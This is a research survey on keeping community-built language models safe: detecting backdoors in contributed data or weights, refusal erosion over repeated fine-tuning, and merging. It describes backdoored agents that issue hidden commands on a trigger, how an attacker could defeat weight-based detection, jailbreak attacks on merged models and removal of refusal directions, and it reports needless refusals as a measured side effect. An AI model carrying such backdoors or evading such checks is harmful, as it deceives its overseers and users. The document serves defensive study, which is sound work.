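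In *ToxScreen*, the tester knows which bad behaviour to look for but has no training data and no clean model. Methods that used gradients to search for the trigger found only other strings that made the model misbehave. Trying about 24,000 random tokens one by one worked better, ranking the real trigger first in 14 of 28 tests, but the researchers had added the trigger to the list. A maintainer who doesn't know the trigger can't do that, and a list of single tokens would miss most trigger phrases.

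Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, can bring out a hidden behaviour without the trigger. At a very high temperature, the backdoored agents in *SilentCall* issued the hidden command on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests, while the clean models never did in 12,000 trials. At the 2% rate, about 150 requests would usually be enough to see the command at least once. But the tester has to recognise it, and Pallakonda and colleagues already knew which command to look for.

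They also tested a monitor that checks each command before it runs. It caught every instance of the one harmful command in the test and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. The monitor doesn't need access to the model's weights and would keep working after release, but it doesn't help with a model that only writes text.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) used only the model's output. Feeding each answer back in as the next prompt exposed the trigger at least once in five of six models, but in only 2.16% of all iterations.

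### Looking inside the model

Some methods examine a model's activations, the numbers its layers produce while it processes a prompt. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that almost perfectly separated prompts containing a backdoor's trigger from other prompts. The researchers already had the triggered prompts, so the method is more useful for explaining a known backdoor than for finding an unknown one.

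Qin, Hua and colleagues knew what the backdoor did but not what triggered it, and tried to work out the trigger from the model's internals. They looked only for triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year. The method worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A maintainer may not have to guess a backdoor's exact trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), one model's backdoor responded to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Ordinary messages about Harry Potter and obsessive messages about other stories did not set it off, but they also produced unusual activations. A broad set of test topics could point towards a trigger if at least one topic is close to it.

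### Comparing two versions

Unlike someone who downloads a stranger's model, a community project has the starting model, the training method and all the data, so it can train one build with a batch of contributions and one without, then look for differences. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), such comparisons can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for.

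*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for backdoor triggers using only the model's parameters. The method measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's response to each token and compares the result with several clean fine-tuned models. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. A related detection score flagged none of six clean models.

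An attacker who controlled the training could defeat the method completely by penalising the signal it detects. Contributors of trained weights have that control, unlike those who contribute only text to a LAB-style project. The method also has not been tested on models much larger than a billion parameters.

Pallakonda and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the parameters overall. The parameters of their backdoored models moved 2.20 and 1.46 times as far as those of the clean ones. But half their training conversations were poisoned. One bad skill among a thousand would probably move the parameters far less, and ordinary variation could hide it.

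Other comparisons use the two models' outputs. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities they give to each possible next token, which can reveal a change even on text unrelated to it. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two methods for describing differences in plain language. Both found that one model had begun to give harmful advice, but failed to detect that another had learned to respond as if its user were a woman.

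| Method | Detection | False alarms | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 models with fixed responses; 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models | The model's files and a score for the behaviour |
| Token list in *ToxScreen* | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests | Many harmless tokens also set off the behaviour in some models | The behaviour, and a list that includes the trigger |
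| High temperature | Hidden command on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests | 0 in 12,000 trials | The weights and a way to recognise the command |
| Command monitor | Every instance of one command | 1.73% of legitimate commands | The commands the agent issues |
| Khilar's comparison | 14 of 14 backdoors in small models | 0 of 6 clean models | The starting model and about five clean fine-tuned ones |

These rates come from different models and backdoors, so they don't show which method is best. A project could reasonably run both Microsoft's scanner and a version comparison on each candidate, since neither requires knowing the trigger. A clean result applies only to the build that was tested. In one *SilentCall* experiment, four models trained on the same data with different seeds carried out the hidden behaviour on between 23% and 99.7% of triggered requests. Another build from the same contributions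 could therefore contain a much stronger backdoor.

### Tests that contributors can read

InstructLab based its tests of contributed skills and knowledge on the contributors' own submissions. These tests could show that a model had learned to answer like the examples, but a model that had only memorised the examples might also do well. If a submission contained a wrong answer, a model that repeated it could score higher than one that answered correctly. Someone other than the contributor should therefore write the questions and check the answers.

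Contributors can also, sometimes unintentionally, raise the model's score on a public safety or ability test without teaching it much beyond the test questions. A teacher may find a good exam question online and submit it as a seed example without knowing that it belongs to a test. The project's duplicate check should therefore cover the test questions too.

The project can reduce this problem by keeping some questions private. TrojAI, for example, evaluated its teams' detectors on data withheld from them. If a candidate gains ten points on the public questions but only one point on similar private ones, the maintainers should suspect that the contributions resemble the public test.

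A private test becomes less reliable as contributors learn from its results. If 5% of useless skills pass by luck, someone who submits 20 versions of a useless skill has a 64% chance that at least one will pass, assuming the results are independent. The maintainers can slow this decline by limiting resubmissions and reporting only the overall result, not the result for each question.

Private questions also make a rejection harder to challenge. If the answer key is wrong, contributors can't find the error, and InstructLab's own reasoning files show that mistakes can get past a project's staff. A sensible arrangement is to publish most of the test, have a few outsiders check the private part, and replace some private questions after each release. The project can then publish the retired questions, so that anyone whose contribution was rejected because of a bad question can prove it.

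## Whether safety behaviour survives repeated retraining

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and co-workers showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) write in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* that as few as ten harmful examples could compromise a model's safety, and that ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly also eroded it.

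That evidence came from single rounds of fine-tuning, but a community-built model goes through many. On InstructLab's planned weekly schedule, small losses of safety behaviour could add up to a large one within a year. Researchers have only recently begun to measure the effect of several rounds in a row. They mostly use LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and then combining them with the original ones.

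### From one round to five

The first broad comparison of remedies still covered only one round of retraining. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 10,000 safety examples and then on one harmless task. Its harmful-answer rate, the share of harmful requests that it answered harmfully, was 66.0% after school mathematics, 46.4% after Python programming and 6.2% after classifying film reviews.

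The most detailed results on repeated retraining come from Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026). They trained two chat models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), on programming, German news summaries and science questions. Each task had its own round of 5,000 examples, and they tried all six orders. They tested each model on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. Before this training, Llama gave harmful answers to 5.8% of the requests and Mistral to 52.1%.

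| Order of tasks | Llama 3 after rounds 1, 2 and 3 (%) | Mistral after rounds 1, 2 and 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 30.4, 30.4, 43.3 | 59.2, 72.5, 76.2 |
| Science, summaries, code | 10.4, 22.1, 19.6 | 65.4, 72.9, 57.9 |
| Summaries, code, science | 28.7, 30.4, 52.1 | 68.3, 66.2, 74.6 |
| Code, science, summaries | 30.4, 34.6, 33.8 | 59.2, 75.0, 73.8 |
| Summaries, science, code | 28.7, 38.8, 24.6 | 68.3, 75.8, 67.1 |
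| Science, code, summaries | 10.4, 22.1, 27.9 | 65.4, 62.5, 62.5 |
| Average | 23.2, 29.7, 33.5 | 64.3, 70.8, 68.7 |

Every sequence left the model less safe than it started, but the order made a large difference. Llama's rate rose only to 10.4% when it trained on the science questions first, but ended at 47.7% on average when they came last. A maintainer who tested each task separately on Llama would have judged the science questions the safest of the three.

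Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, followed a model for longer. They trained Llama 2's chat version on medicine, law and code, then added finance and general science, with 5,000 examples in each round. Their safety score averages refusals on HarmBench, truthfulness on TruthfulQA and lack of bias on a third test. With ordinary fine-tuning, the score fell from 91.4 to 43.6 after three rounds and 24.9 after five. The order of the first three subjects hardly mattered here, as the score after three rounds stayed between 40.5 and 44.9 across all six orders.

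The starting average of 91.4 is puzzling because it requires a score of at least 74.2 on TruthfulQA, even with perfect scores on the other two tests. No fine-tuned model in the study by Bach and colleagues scored above 50.2 on that test, although the two groups used different models and may have scored it differently. The shape of the SafeAnchor curves is probably more informative than their absolute values.

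Bach and colleagues trained three models in four rounds, on general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. With ordinary fine-tuning, harmful-answer rates averaged 36.7% for Qwen2.5, 44.2% for Llama 3.1 and 16.6% for Qwen3 across the rounds. They don't report the rate after each round, so their results can't show whether the damage accumulates.

### Whether the loss compounds

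Suppose a model loses a fixed share d of its remaining refusals in each round. After t rounds it keeps

R(t) = R(0) · (1 − d)^t

where R(0) is the share of harmful requests it refused at the start. If d is 2%, the model keeps 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of its original refusals after 20 rounds. If it instead lost 2% of the original number each time, it would keep 60%.

The five-round results from Guo and colleagues allow a rough test. The table gives the safety score after each round and, in brackets, the share of the previous score that the model lost.

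| Round | Ordinary fine-tuning | With 10% safety examples | SafeAnchor method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| 1, medicine | 78.3 (14%) | 82.5 (10%) | 89.8 (1.8%) |
| 2, law | 61.5 (21%) | 73.8 (11%) | 87.1 (3.0%) |
| 3, code | 43.6 (29%) | 64.8 (12%) | 85.2 (2.2%) |
| 4, finance | 32.7 (25%) | 57.2 (12%) | 83.4 (2.1%) |
| 5, science | 24.9 (24%) | 50.9 (11%) | 81.6 (2.2%) |

With safety examples mixed in, the model lost a nearly constant share of its safety behaviour each round, as the formula predicts. Ordinary fine-tuning was worse at first, because the share lost grew for three rounds.

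The SafeAnchor column is close to the 2% example, but five rounds are too few to show whether the score falls by a constant share or a constant number of points each round. Both patterns fit, and their predictions never differ by more than 0.2 points over the five rounds, while results with different seeds varied by about one point. After 20 rounds, losing a constant share would leave 64% of the original score, and losing a constant number of points would leave 57%.

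In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results, by contrast, the damage slowed over successive rounds instead of compounding at a steady rate. On average, Llama lost 18% of its safe answers in the first round, 9% of the remainder in the second and 5% in the third. Mistral recovered slightly in the third round.

Part of the damage may depend on the amount of training rather than the number of rounds. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also divided 5,000 programming examples into three rounds. Llama's harmful-answer rate was 28.7% after the three rounds and 30.4% after a single round of 5,000. Mistral's rate was higher after three rounds (69.6%) than after one (59.2%). Each result comes from a single run, so the difference between the models could be noise.

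Safety can also decline slowly at first and then collapse. This happened to Qwen3-8B during a training run in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026). A maintainer who extrapolated from the early decline would have greatly overestimated the model's later safety.

Fixed compounding is therefore a convenient assumption for planning, but the measured curves don't establish it. The longest sequence tested has five rounds, which would have taken five weeks on InstructLab's intended schedule. The models all have 2 to 9 billion parameters. Larger models may not be safer, since Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which they tended more strongly to revert to pretrained behaviour.

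### Why refusals fade

One explanation is that safety training mostly teaches a model to begin its answer with a few words of refusal, which later training can easily change. Refusals are repetitive. In tests reported in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026), half of Llama 3's responses to harmful requests began with the same few words.

Zhang and colleagues trained three models to refuse after they had already started a bad answer, using three styles of refusal, then fine-tuned them on 10,000 harmless examples. In eight of the nine comparisons, these models ended up less safe than those trained on ordinary refusals. They often lost less safety during the fine-tuning, but mainly because they were already much less safe when it began. This suggests that the position of the refusal is not the main problem, since the training should have helped if it were.

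The wording of the refusal made more difference. After further training on mathematics, a model that had learned fixed refusals refused 16.2% of harmful requests, down from 60.6%. One that had learned to explain what was wrong with each request refused 34.2%, down from 67.7%. The explanations were also about four times as long as the fixed refusals, so the experiment doesn't show whether length or content helped preserve the behaviour.

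A second explanation concerns the direction in which training moves a model's parameters. If learning law requires changes to the same combinations of parameters that produce refusals, the refusals will suffer. Guo and colleagues tested this by intervening. They found about eight directions per layer that mattered most for a set of safety examples, and removed the part of each update that lay along them:

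g′ = g − VVᵀg

Here g is the update that the new task calls for, and the columns of V are the safety-related directions. Identifying these directions but leaving the updates unchanged gave a score of 44.2 after three rounds. Removing the parts of the updates that lie along these directions raised it to 79.6. This is good evidence that overlap between the updates and these directions causes much of the loss, at least on the paper's combined score.

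But keeping a model's internals close to the original does not guarantee that it stays safe. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured the direction in Mistral's activations that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones, before and after training. A similarity of 1 would mean the direction had not changed. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the similarity to 0.737 and produced a 69.6% harmful-answer rate. Training with refusal examples reduced it to 0.718 and produced a rate of 1.0%. The direction had changed by about the same amount in both models, so a maintainer who monitored only this measure would have learned almost nothing about their safety.

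The third explanation is that a model forgets how to refuse the way it forgets any other skill. Alssum and colleagues take this view, and the success of replay supports it. However, the models in the six-order study forgot very little else. Even without replay, their scores on the earlier tasks fell by no more than 2.3 points on average, while their harmful-answer rates rose by 16.6 points for Mistral and 27.7 for Llama.

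Refusals sometimes came back, too. In one sequence, Llama's harmful-answer rate fell from 38.8% to 24.6% after a round of training on programming examples. Those examples are unlikely to have taught it to refuse, so the earlier rounds had probably suppressed its refusals without erasing them. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also argues that general forgetting can't fully explain the loss of refusals, although its evidence comes from training on ten harmful examples, which directly trains the model not to refuse.

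These explanations can all be partly true. The overlapping-updates explanation has the strongest experimental support, and short, formulaic refusals may be easier for such updates to disturb.

### Replaying safety examples

LAB used replay to preserve knowledge and skills, and the same method can preserve refusals if the replayed data include them. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 safety examples to each round of 5,000. The safety examples paired 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests with helpful answers.

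They used the examples in two ways. One was to train the model on the written answers. The other was to train it to match the score that the starting model gave each possible next word. The table shows averages over three orders. Needless refusals are the share of difficult but harmless requests that the model refused.

| Training | Mistral, harmful answers | Mistral, needless refusals | Llama 3, harmful answers | Llama 3, needless refusals |
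|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Written answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Starting model's scores | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Written answers made both models much safer than the originals, but Mistral then refused two-thirds of the difficult harmless requests. Llama already refused most of them. On an easier set, Llama's needless refusals rose from 4.8% to 24.9% with written answers, but were 4.5% with the starting model's scores. Performance on the three tasks hardly changed with any of these methods, so a project that tested only ability would have missed the extra refusals.

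The better choice depends on the starting model. Copying its scores makes sense if it already behaves well, but it also preserves the model's faults. Changing the mix of examples can also help. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, Mistral's needless refusals fell by 11 to 15 points in two orders, while its harmful answers rose by 1 to 6 points.

Replay can work with very few examples. Alssum and colleagues used 250 safety examples alongside 5,000 mathematics problems and matched the scores of the safety-trained model. Replay lowered the harmful-answer rate from 66.0% to 0.5% and mathematics accuracy from 24.8% to 22.0%. When a tenth of the task data was harmful, the harmful-answer rate was 2.3% with 250 safety examples and 3.5% with 50. The rate of needless refusals in that experiment was 14.4%, compared with 1.3% without replay. The comparison omits the safety-trained model,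 which may have refused many of those requests from the start.

Replay worked much less well for Guo and colleagues. Their model lost almost a third of its safety score in three rounds, even with 10% safety examples mixed in. Those examples came from a different dataset, and the score also measures truthfulness and bias, which refusal examples do little to protect. A maintainer should therefore choose replay examples for each kind of safety behaviour the project wants to keep.

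### Other remedies

The full SafeAnchor method combines restricted updates with regular safety checks and short repairs. After three rounds it kept a safety score of 85.2, compared with 43.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. It reduced performance on the new subjects by 1.3 points and took about 30% more computing time. Guo and colleagues don't report needless refusals, so these figures may not cover all of the method's drawbacks.

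Other ways of restricting updates have been less reliable. Safe LoRA adjusts the updates after training to fit the difference between the model before and after its original instruction and safety training. In tests by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, it reduced Llama's harmful-answer rate from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised needless refusals from 11.1% to 43.7%. At the same setting, it had no effect on Mistral. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method that discourages changes to individually important parameters, reduced the harmful-answer rate only from 66.0% to 44.8% after mathematics training in experiments by Alssum and colleagues. When programming was the new task, it also cut the model's success on programming problems from 20.7% to 8.5%.

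Another option is to leave out the training examples that do the most damage. Bach and colleagues computed how strongly each example would change the model, then trained on the 20% of each batch closest to the median. The average harmful-answer rate fell from 36.7% to 10.2% for Qwen2.5, from 44.2% to 18.3% for Llama 3.1 and from 16.6% to 6.0% for Qwen3. Average task scores improved for both Qwen models and barely changed for Llama. Training took 1.5 times as long. Needless refusals were again not reported.

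The filter can be loosened to keep more of what volunteers contribute. Discarding four-fifths of it would be hard to defend, and Qwen3's harmful-answer rate was still only 6.6% when it trained on three-fifths of each batch.

The filter would be more likely to drop contributions with short answers, though. The examples with the strongest effect had answers of 11.5 tokens on average, compared with 54.6 for those near the median. Many were classification tasks or questions with a short answer. Bach and colleagues think they do damage because the model would normally give a longer answer, so a brief one requires a large change. InstructLab's synonyms skill, with its short lists, is a contribution the filter might drop. A maintainer could ask for slightly fuller answers instead, although nobody has tested whether that helps.

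Finally, a project can repeat the safety training. The repairs in SafeAnchor took 200 training steps and about five minutes. They raised the safety measure from 86.2 to 88.9 on average and lowered scores on the new subjects by 0.3 points. Repairs four times as long raised safety by only another 0.3 points and lowered the subject scores by 1.4 points.

Repeated safety training works only if no other training follows it. Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones, and its harmful-answer rate fell to 0.2% or less. After further fine-tuning on Alpaca, the rate rose to 71–75%. Explaining refusals instead of using a fixed phrase reduced such losses but did not prevent them. It caused few extra needless refusals (9.6%, compared with 9.2% for fixed phrases), which makes it one of the improvements with smaller drawbacks.

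### Continuing from the last release or rebuilding

A maintainer can train each release from the previous one, or start from the original model each time and train it on all accepted contributions. None of these studies compares the two approaches over many rounds, so the maintainer has only indirect evidence for choosing between them.

Continuing to train the same model takes much less compute than rebuilding it each round. Suppose a project's first release used 1.2 million examples, as LAB did, and each later round adds 50,000. With 10% replay, 20 further rounds would use 1.1 million examples in total. Rebuilding every time would use 34.5 million, about 31 times as many.

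Rebuilding stops damage passing from one release to the next, but the dataset grows, and larger datasets do more harm to safety behaviour. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, increasing the training data from 3,000 to 50,000 harmless examples lowered a safety score from 3.8 to −0.3. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite an experiment by Ung and others in which models lost more safety when task training came after safety training than when it came before. The project should therefore put safety training last.

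The starting point also matters, because a volunteer project that starts from a raw pretrained model may struggle to match a large company's safety training. When Zhang and colleagues gave the raw version of Llama 3 their own safety training, it still answered 35% of harmful requests harmfully. Meta's finished chat version did so 5.8% of the time in the six-order study, though on different requests. Unless a project has good safety data of its own, it would probably do better to rebuild from the finished chat version and still end with safety training.

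Rebuilding also makes it easier to remove a contribution. If a maintainer discovers after round 20 that a skill accepted in round 3 was poisoned, a project that rebuilds can leave it out of the next build. A project that trains each release from the previous one would have to go back to the round 2 release and repeat 18 rounds, or try to train the behaviour away.

A compromise is to continue training for a few rounds and then rebuild. In the same example, rebuilding every fifth round would take about 8.2 million examples, roughly a quarter of the number needed to rebuild every round. This is reasonable only with some protection in the rounds between, because users would have any damaged releases until the next rebuild. Over five rounds, a model trained with the SafeAnchor method lost 11% of its original safety score, compared with 73% under ordinary fine-tuning.

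## Whether safety behaviour survives combining contributed weights

Replay and rebuilding both require the project to hold the training data, and some contributors can't hand theirs over. A hospital may be unable to publish its discharge letters, but it could fine-tune the shared model on them on site and send back only the changed parameters. The project would then combine the parameters from several such contributors by weight merging.

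Averaging finished models also spreads the cost of training. Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, took about 45 minutes on eight H100s, which are fast data-centre processors, to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on one task. Averaging needs no such hardware, so a project could leave nearly all the training to its contributors and pay mainly for storage and tests.

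The arrangement only partly protects privacy, because a model can memorise its training data, as Furukawa and Oprea's did. The hospital would have to check for memorised data before sending anything.

Reviewers no longer have the text, so they can't compare its answers with a source or look for copied passages. The contributor can describe the data, but the project can't confirm the description. If one of the hospital's letters gave a wrong dose, the maintainers would find out only by asking the model the right question.

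### Averaging and task arithmetic

Averaging works for n contributed models just as it does for two:

θ_new = (1/n) · (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ)

Task arithmetic works with the changes instead of the finished models. If θ₀ is the shared model that everyone started from, contributor i's change is

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

and the merged model is

θ_new = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

The maintainer chooses the merge weights λ, which set the strength of each change. Averaging sets every λ to 1/n for n contributors, so with eight contributors each change is applied at an eighth of its strength.

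A model with only two parameters is enough to show how contributions interact.

| Model | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Contributor A | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Contributor B | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Average of A and B | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Task arithmetic, both λ = 1 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

A and B move the first parameter in opposite directions, and the average keeps only a tenth of A's change. If A had used that parameter to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, averaging would remove most of the effect. A and B move the second parameter in the same direction, and task arithmetic moves it twice as far as either of them did. If refusals begin to fail once that parameter passes 1.6, the merged model would be unsafe even if A and B had both truthfully reported that their own models were safe.

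Two popular refinements, TIES and DARE, are meant to reduce such conflicts. TIES drops the smallest changes and, where contributors disagree about a parameter's direction, keeps only the changes in the direction with the larger total. In the example, it would keep A's change to the first parameter and ignore B's. DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. Both methods are designed to preserve skills, not safety behaviour, as Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Skills Meet Safety*.

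Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, tried to combine two kinds of safety training. They trained one copy of Gemma 3, a Google model with a billion parameters, to grade how harmful a request is on a four-level scale, and another to refuse disguised harmful requests. The first graded 77.0% of requests correctly, and the second refused 88.0% of the disguised ones. When they merged the two copies equally, using each of four methods, the merged models still refused 81% to 85% of the disguised requests but graded at most 12.9% of requests correctly. The merged models also refused 19% to 27% of harmless requests, compared with 7% for the original model.

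The two changes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they did not oppose each other. But the refusal change, which came from 262,000 examples, was four to five times as large in every layer as the grading change, which came from about 9,000. Choudhary and colleagues therefore blame the difference in size. That explanation fits TIES well, because TIES favours large changes.

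Size can't be the whole explanation, though. With the refusal model retrained on only 9,000 examples, three of the four methods still gave a grading accuracy of 10.5% or less. The fourth reached 20.0%, but the refusal rate fell to 29.2%. Perhaps a precise skill such as four-level grading stops working at half strength, while a less precise behaviour such as refusing survives. A project that tested only refusals would have concluded that the original merge preserved safety quite well.

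### ColD Fusion

*ColD Fusion* (Don-Yehiya, Venezian and colleagues, 2022) is the closest thing to a trial of a community that contributes weights. In each round, every contributor downloads the current model, fine-tunes it on a private dataset and sends back the parameters. A central repository averages these parameters to produce the starting model for the next round.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues simulated eight contributors per round by drawing eight datasets from a pool of 35, and ran 30 rounds with five seeds. They started from RoBERTa, a small model used mostly to classify text. They then fine-tuned the shared model on each dataset separately and compared the results with those from fine-tuning the original RoBERTa. The shared model was up to 2.33 points better on average, while training one model on all the datasets together gained 1.62 points and averaging the contributors' models just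 once gained 0.92. The shared model beat the original on 75% of the datasets and was 1.73 points worse on its worst dataset.

Small contributors could take part with little loss of accuracy. When the researchers divided 50,000 examples among more contributors, final accuracy hardly changed, although each doubling of contributors added about two rounds.

None of these tests concerned safety. The models were text classifiers, which choose a category instead of writing answers, so they had no refusal behaviour that merging could weaken. The simulated contributors were also all honest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that a real platform would need a way to keep out malicious or faulty models. They suggest testing the shared model regularly, undoing harmful updates, and measuring how far each contributor moved the parameters.

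Measuring the size of each change would expose a file of random numbers, but it might also flag the large change in Choudhary and colleagues' experiment that made the model refuse more. Limiting the size of each contributor's change would be more useful than rejecting large changes outright, because the project could shrink an oversized change to the limit and still use it. This would limit each contributor's influence, but it wouldn't show that a contribution is safe, because a small change can still be harmful.

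### Why the safety results conflict

The best-known warning about merging is *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli and co-workers, 2024), which found that an unsafe model can pass its behaviour on to the merged model even when the others are safe. Zhe and colleagues found almost no harmful answers in a control measurement on merged models. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) found that a model's safety score dropped sharply after a little of its pretrained version was mixed into it.

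| Study | Models combined | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhe and colleagues | Pairs of fine-tuned Llama 2 chat models | Harmful answers | Near 0% | 0% |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama 3.1 chat with a mathematics model | Harmful answers | 17% | As low as 7% |
| Ma and colleagues | Mistral chat with a mathematics or uncensored model | Harmful answers | 48% | 51% to 65% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen2.5 chat with an uncensored model | Harmful answers | 20% | Up to 61% |
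| Hu and colleagues | Gemma 3 chat with 10% pretrained weights | ToxiGen safety score | 86.4 | 58.2 |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 chat with 10% pretrained weights | ToxiGen safety score | 82.8 | 58.1 |

Much of the disagreement comes from which models the researchers merged. Zhe and colleagues took finished chat models and fine-tuned them gently, with one pass over each of five ordinary datasets. These models still refused nearly all plainly worded harmful requests, so none of the ten possible pairs included a model that often complied with them. The harmful-answer rate was 0.0 for both sizes of Llama 2 and between 0.01 and 0.04 for four other model families. The paper doesn't give the unit, but even if these are fractions, the highest rate is only 4%.

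An uncensored model, which somebody has altered to stop it refusing, is much closer to the situation Hammoud and co-workers warned about. But the 61% in the table overstates the danger of one such model among many, because Ma and colleagues merged one change at a time, and at λ = 1 that amounts to using the uncensored model itself. The harmful-answer rate rose steadily with λ. In an average of eight contributors, λ would be 0.125, below the lowest value they tried, so the damage would probably be much smaller.

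The starting model matters as well. Adding mathematics made Mistral less safe but not Llama or Qwen, which had lower harmful-answer rates to begin with. Ma and colleagues attribute most of the apparent improvement in Llama and Qwen to an error in scoring answers about copyrighted text, so the two are best described as no less safe than before. The merging method made little difference. Across 120 merged models, results from the four methods they tried differed by at most 3.5 percentage points.

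Hu and colleagues instead mixed a chat model with its own pretrained version, which lacked the later training that teaches refusals. This made the model less overconfident, as they intended. With 10% pretrained weights, Gemma also kept almost all of its ability to follow instructions (76.2%, down from 77.1%) and did slightly better on a hard knowledge test (41.4%, up from 39.8%). But its safety score fell by 28 points, which tests of ability would not have shown.

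Hu and colleagues describe the ToxiGen score as a measure of toxic output, but the evaluation software they used normally runs ToxiGen as a quiz in which the model judges whether a statement is hateful. Gemma scored 43.2 or 43.3 with every mixture that was at least half pretrained, as one would expect if it gave the same answer to every question. If they ran ToxiGen as a quiz, the merged models became worse at recognising hateful text, and the study doesn't show whether they would write it. This would fit Choudhary and colleagues' finding that merging damaged the recognition of harm far more than it damaged refusals.

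Hu and colleagues also tested the models for knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, and the scores changed little. With 10% pretrained weights, Gemma's score rose from 56.4 to 58.3 and Qwen's from 58.4 to 62.1. Chat models generally still have such knowledge but are trained to withhold it, so a maintainer can learn little from testing the knowledge itself about whether a merge weakened refusals.

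### Testing the combination

Most of these measurements use fixed, plainly worded requests, and on those the Qwen and Llama merges looked about equally safe. Ma and colleagues also ran an automated attack that searches for wording to get past a model's refusals, using a random sample of 50 requests. The harmful-answer rate for the Qwen mathematics merges rose from 10–24% to 28–38%, while the Llama merges stayed at 12% or below. A second attack, which tries six publicly known prompt templates, produced rates of 66–76% for Qwen and 22–24% for Llama.

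The original Qwen model's rate also doubled under the first attack, from 24% to 48%, so merging did not create Qwen's weakness. A maintainer should therefore attack the starting model in the same way, to avoid blaming the merge for a weakness that was already there.

*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes models that each passed safety tests alone but became unsafe once combined. A contributor's safety report, even an honest and thorough one, therefore can't replace testing the merged model. The project only has to test the combination it intends to release, not all 255 that eight contributions can form. It has to test again whenever it adds or drops a contributor or changes a merge weight.

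Maintainers can search for the cause of a failed test more easily with contributed weights than with contributed data, because they don't have to retrain at each step. They just average a different set of files, and the same files give the same model if the merging method involves no random choices. With eight contributors, they could leave out each one's weights in turn and test all eight merges, perhaps within a day.

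### Making a merge safer

The cheapest defence is to mix the merged model with the original safe one. If the maintainers give the merged model a share α and the original the rest, the result is

(1 − α)θ₀ + α(θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + … + λₙτₙ) = θ₀ + α(λ₁τ₁ + … + λₙτₙ)

so the mixing simply weakens every contribution by the same factor. In Ma and colleagues' experiment with Qwen and the uncensored model, this would move the harmful-answer rate from 61% at full strength towards the original 20%. It would also weaken whatever useful skills the other contributors had added. For a model like Mistral, returning to the original still leaves a rate of 48%. And "original" has to mean the finished chat model, because Hu and colleagues' results show what can happen with the pretrained one.

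A project can also add the weight changes from safety training as a separate contribution. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) did this with Llama 3 models specialised in medicine and finance, and reports substantial improvements in safety with little or no loss on specialist tests. But Song and Zheng note that subtracting the safety changes from a safe model can recover an unsafe one. Publishing the changes separately makes this slightly easier, though anyone can already download uncensored versions of popular models.

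*SafeMERGE* (2025) repairs only the layers that seem to need it. The project first trains a second model on harmful requests paired with safe answers. For each layer of the contributed model, it calculates the cosine similarity between the contributor's change and a set of directions associated with safety. If the similarity falls below a threshold, it merges that layer with the same layer of the safe model. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, it would merge a layer that scores 0.3 and leave layers that score 0.6 and 0.8 unchanged. A higher threshold repairs more layers but risks losing more of the new skill.

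*SafeMERGE* argues that this balances safety and usefulness better than Safe LoRA. Since one Safe LoRA setting helped Llama but not Mistral, a maintainer should check that the chosen threshold flags a sensible number of layers in their model.

Ma and colleagues propose a check that needs no text or training. They compared a chat model with a public copy altered to stop refusing, and used the difference to find the directions that matter for refusing. When they deleted the most important direction in each layer of Qwen, the harmful-answer rate rose from 20% to 64%, while accuracy fell only from 80% to 79% in school mathematics and from 74% to 73% in general knowledge. Maintainers can measure how much of a contributed change lies along these directions and subtract that part before merging, much as SafeAnchor does during training.

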